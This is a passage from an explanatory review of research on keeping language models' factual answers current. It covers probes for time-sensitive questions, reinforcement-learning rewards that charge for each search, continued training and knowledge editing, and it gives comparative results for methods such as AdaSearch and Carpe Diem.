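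On its own, the time classifier was right 99.4% of the time, but that figure is probably misleading. In both the training and test data, the time-sensitive questions were ones GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia tables, and the fixed ones came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The two sources differ in style, so the classifier could tell them apart without learning anything about which facts change. The method scored poorly when Pletenev and colleagues tried it on EverGreenQA, where changing and fixed questions come from the same users.

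The system also made needless searches. On a reading test that required no outside facts, the 7-billion-parameter version ran searches on half the questions and scored about 5 points lower than it did without searching. The 13-billion-parameter version ran searches on only 4% of the questions.

These classifiers are internal probes. The probe that Elbadry and colleagues trained to detect changed facts could serve the same purpose, although it may rely partly on the year in the question. A probe is attractive as a trigger because it reuses numbers the model already computes, so it adds almost no delay. If its output were a reliable probability, a product could multiply it by the harm of a stale answer and apply the rule directly.

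A probe that reads only the question would still miss cases like the foreword for the programming book, because nothing in that request is about whether Tony Hoare is alive. The probe would also have to read the model's activations as the model writes each name in its draft. Nobody seems to have tested that on facts that have changed.

### Paying for each search

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses reinforcement learning to teach models when to search. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does not penalize unnecessary searches. Search-R1, an early system of this kind, searched on nearly every question.

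The obvious correction is to penalize searches. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward of 1 point for a right answer minus 0.05 for each search, with nothing for a wrong answer. The paper compared this with IKEA, which has a more elaborate reward, and with its own method, also called AdaSearch. That method first trains the model to answer questions both from memory and with search. It then samples several answers from memory to each training question and labels the question as needing no search if at least half are right. Finally, it rewards the model for predicting that label. The table gives averages over seven tests for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

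| Method | Right answers overall | Right when it answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (no charge) | 38.1% | Almost always searched |
| Charge per search | 33.2% | 36.1% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 45.0% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 45.1% |

With a simple charge, the model skipped searches that it needed. Almost two thirds of its answers from memory were wrong. This is surprising, because 0.05 points is a small price for a better chance of earning 1. A likely reason is that the training compares attempts at the same question and rescales the differences between them. If every attempt is right, the charge is the only difference left, and it can have a large effect. AdaSearch avoids the charge altogether and made 34% to 38% fewer searches than Search-R1. But more than half of its answers from memory were still wrong, so it hardly solved the problem. (A Llama model of the same size did somewhat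 better, with 53% right.)

Lin and colleagues didn't test any of this on changing facts. Their search engine used a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, and their questions came from standard tests such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Qwen2.5's training text is newer than that copy, so a search could give the model older facts but not newer ones.

Training on such data could make stale answers more common. If the key lists Tom Wolf as governor, a model that recalls Wolf gets credit for knowing the answer and learns that questions about governors need no search. *SAAS* (2026) has a similar weakness. It compares attempts with and without search to find out which questions the model can answer alone, and penalises unnecessary searches. A question's label can change as the model improves, but it depends on whether an answer matches the key, not on whether the key will stay true. *SAAS* trains for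 accuracy first and adds the penalties later, so that the model doesn't stop searching altogether.

*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes several more methods, but none of their rules takes account of how quickly an answer changes. One system, R1-Searcher++, even trains the model to memorise facts it has looked up so that it needs fewer searches later. This saves money when a fact rarely changes, such as the capital of Australia, but if the model memorises the name of a minister, that knowledge will go out of date.

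The same training could work for changing facts if the questions mixed facts that changed after the model's cutoff with facts that didn't. The developer would provide live search and grade against current answers. With a perfect search engine and a penalty of 0.05 per search, searching would raise the expected reward whenever the stored answer had more than a 5% chance of being wrong. The developer would have to test the model on facts not used in training, since it could otherwise succeed by memorizing the new answers. Varying the reward with the harm of a mistake would also matter, because under a flat penalty the model would have no more incentive to check a drug dose than a pub quiz answer.

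### Renewing the facts instead

Developers can also update a model's stored knowledge by training it further on new text (continued training) or by changing a small part of its parameters to replace a particular fact (knowledge editing).

Kim and colleagues' *Carpe Diem* shows that continued training can fail to replace outdated facts and can also make a model forget facts that haven't changed. After six monthly rounds of training on Wikipedia's changes, their T5 model gave the updated answer to 2.05% of the questions about changed facts and the outdated answer to 2.10%. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 5.17% to 3.11%, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Training a small set of added parameters reduced the forgetting, but didn't make updated answers clearly more common than outdated ones. When the model could look up passages instead, it gave the updated answer 21% of the time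 and the outdated one 4%.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the training signal was too weak to displace the old facts. The model is small and dates from 2019, so these scores are a poor guide to what developers could achieve today. Researchers are still working on better methods. *RING* (2026), for example, trains a model on large amounts of new material, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to write out the relevant stored passage before answering.

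Even perfect updates would only shorten the time gap. If a developer updated a model every month, the chance that a post with a four-year average tenure had a new holder since the last update would never exceed about 2%, compared with 31% after 18 months without an update. For a fact that lasts a month on average, the chance would still reach 63% just before the next update. Before anyone can edit a fact in a model, somebody must also notice that it has changed. The edit may then leave related facts unchanged. Similarly, when van Adrichem and colleagues edited the year implied by a model's verb tense, the year the model stated did not change.

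Neither method teaches a model to warn that its answer may be outdated. A model that has learned "Josh Shapiro" in place of "Tom Wolf" will name Shapiro just as readily after he leaves office. More frequent updates may weaken the incentive to warn, because a grader who checks an answer soon after an update will almost always find it still true.

Phukan and colleagues do see one way newer training text could help a model decide what to check. If the text mentions a coming election or a person's failing health, the model has a reason to look up the outcome, even if the text ends before the event. They also give an example of a problem that checking alone would miss. Someone asks where to go on safari next month, and a drought has driven the animals away from a popular reserve. A model that checks whether the reserve is open will find that it is, and recommend it. To check whether the animals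 are still there, the model would need to have been trained on text about the drought.
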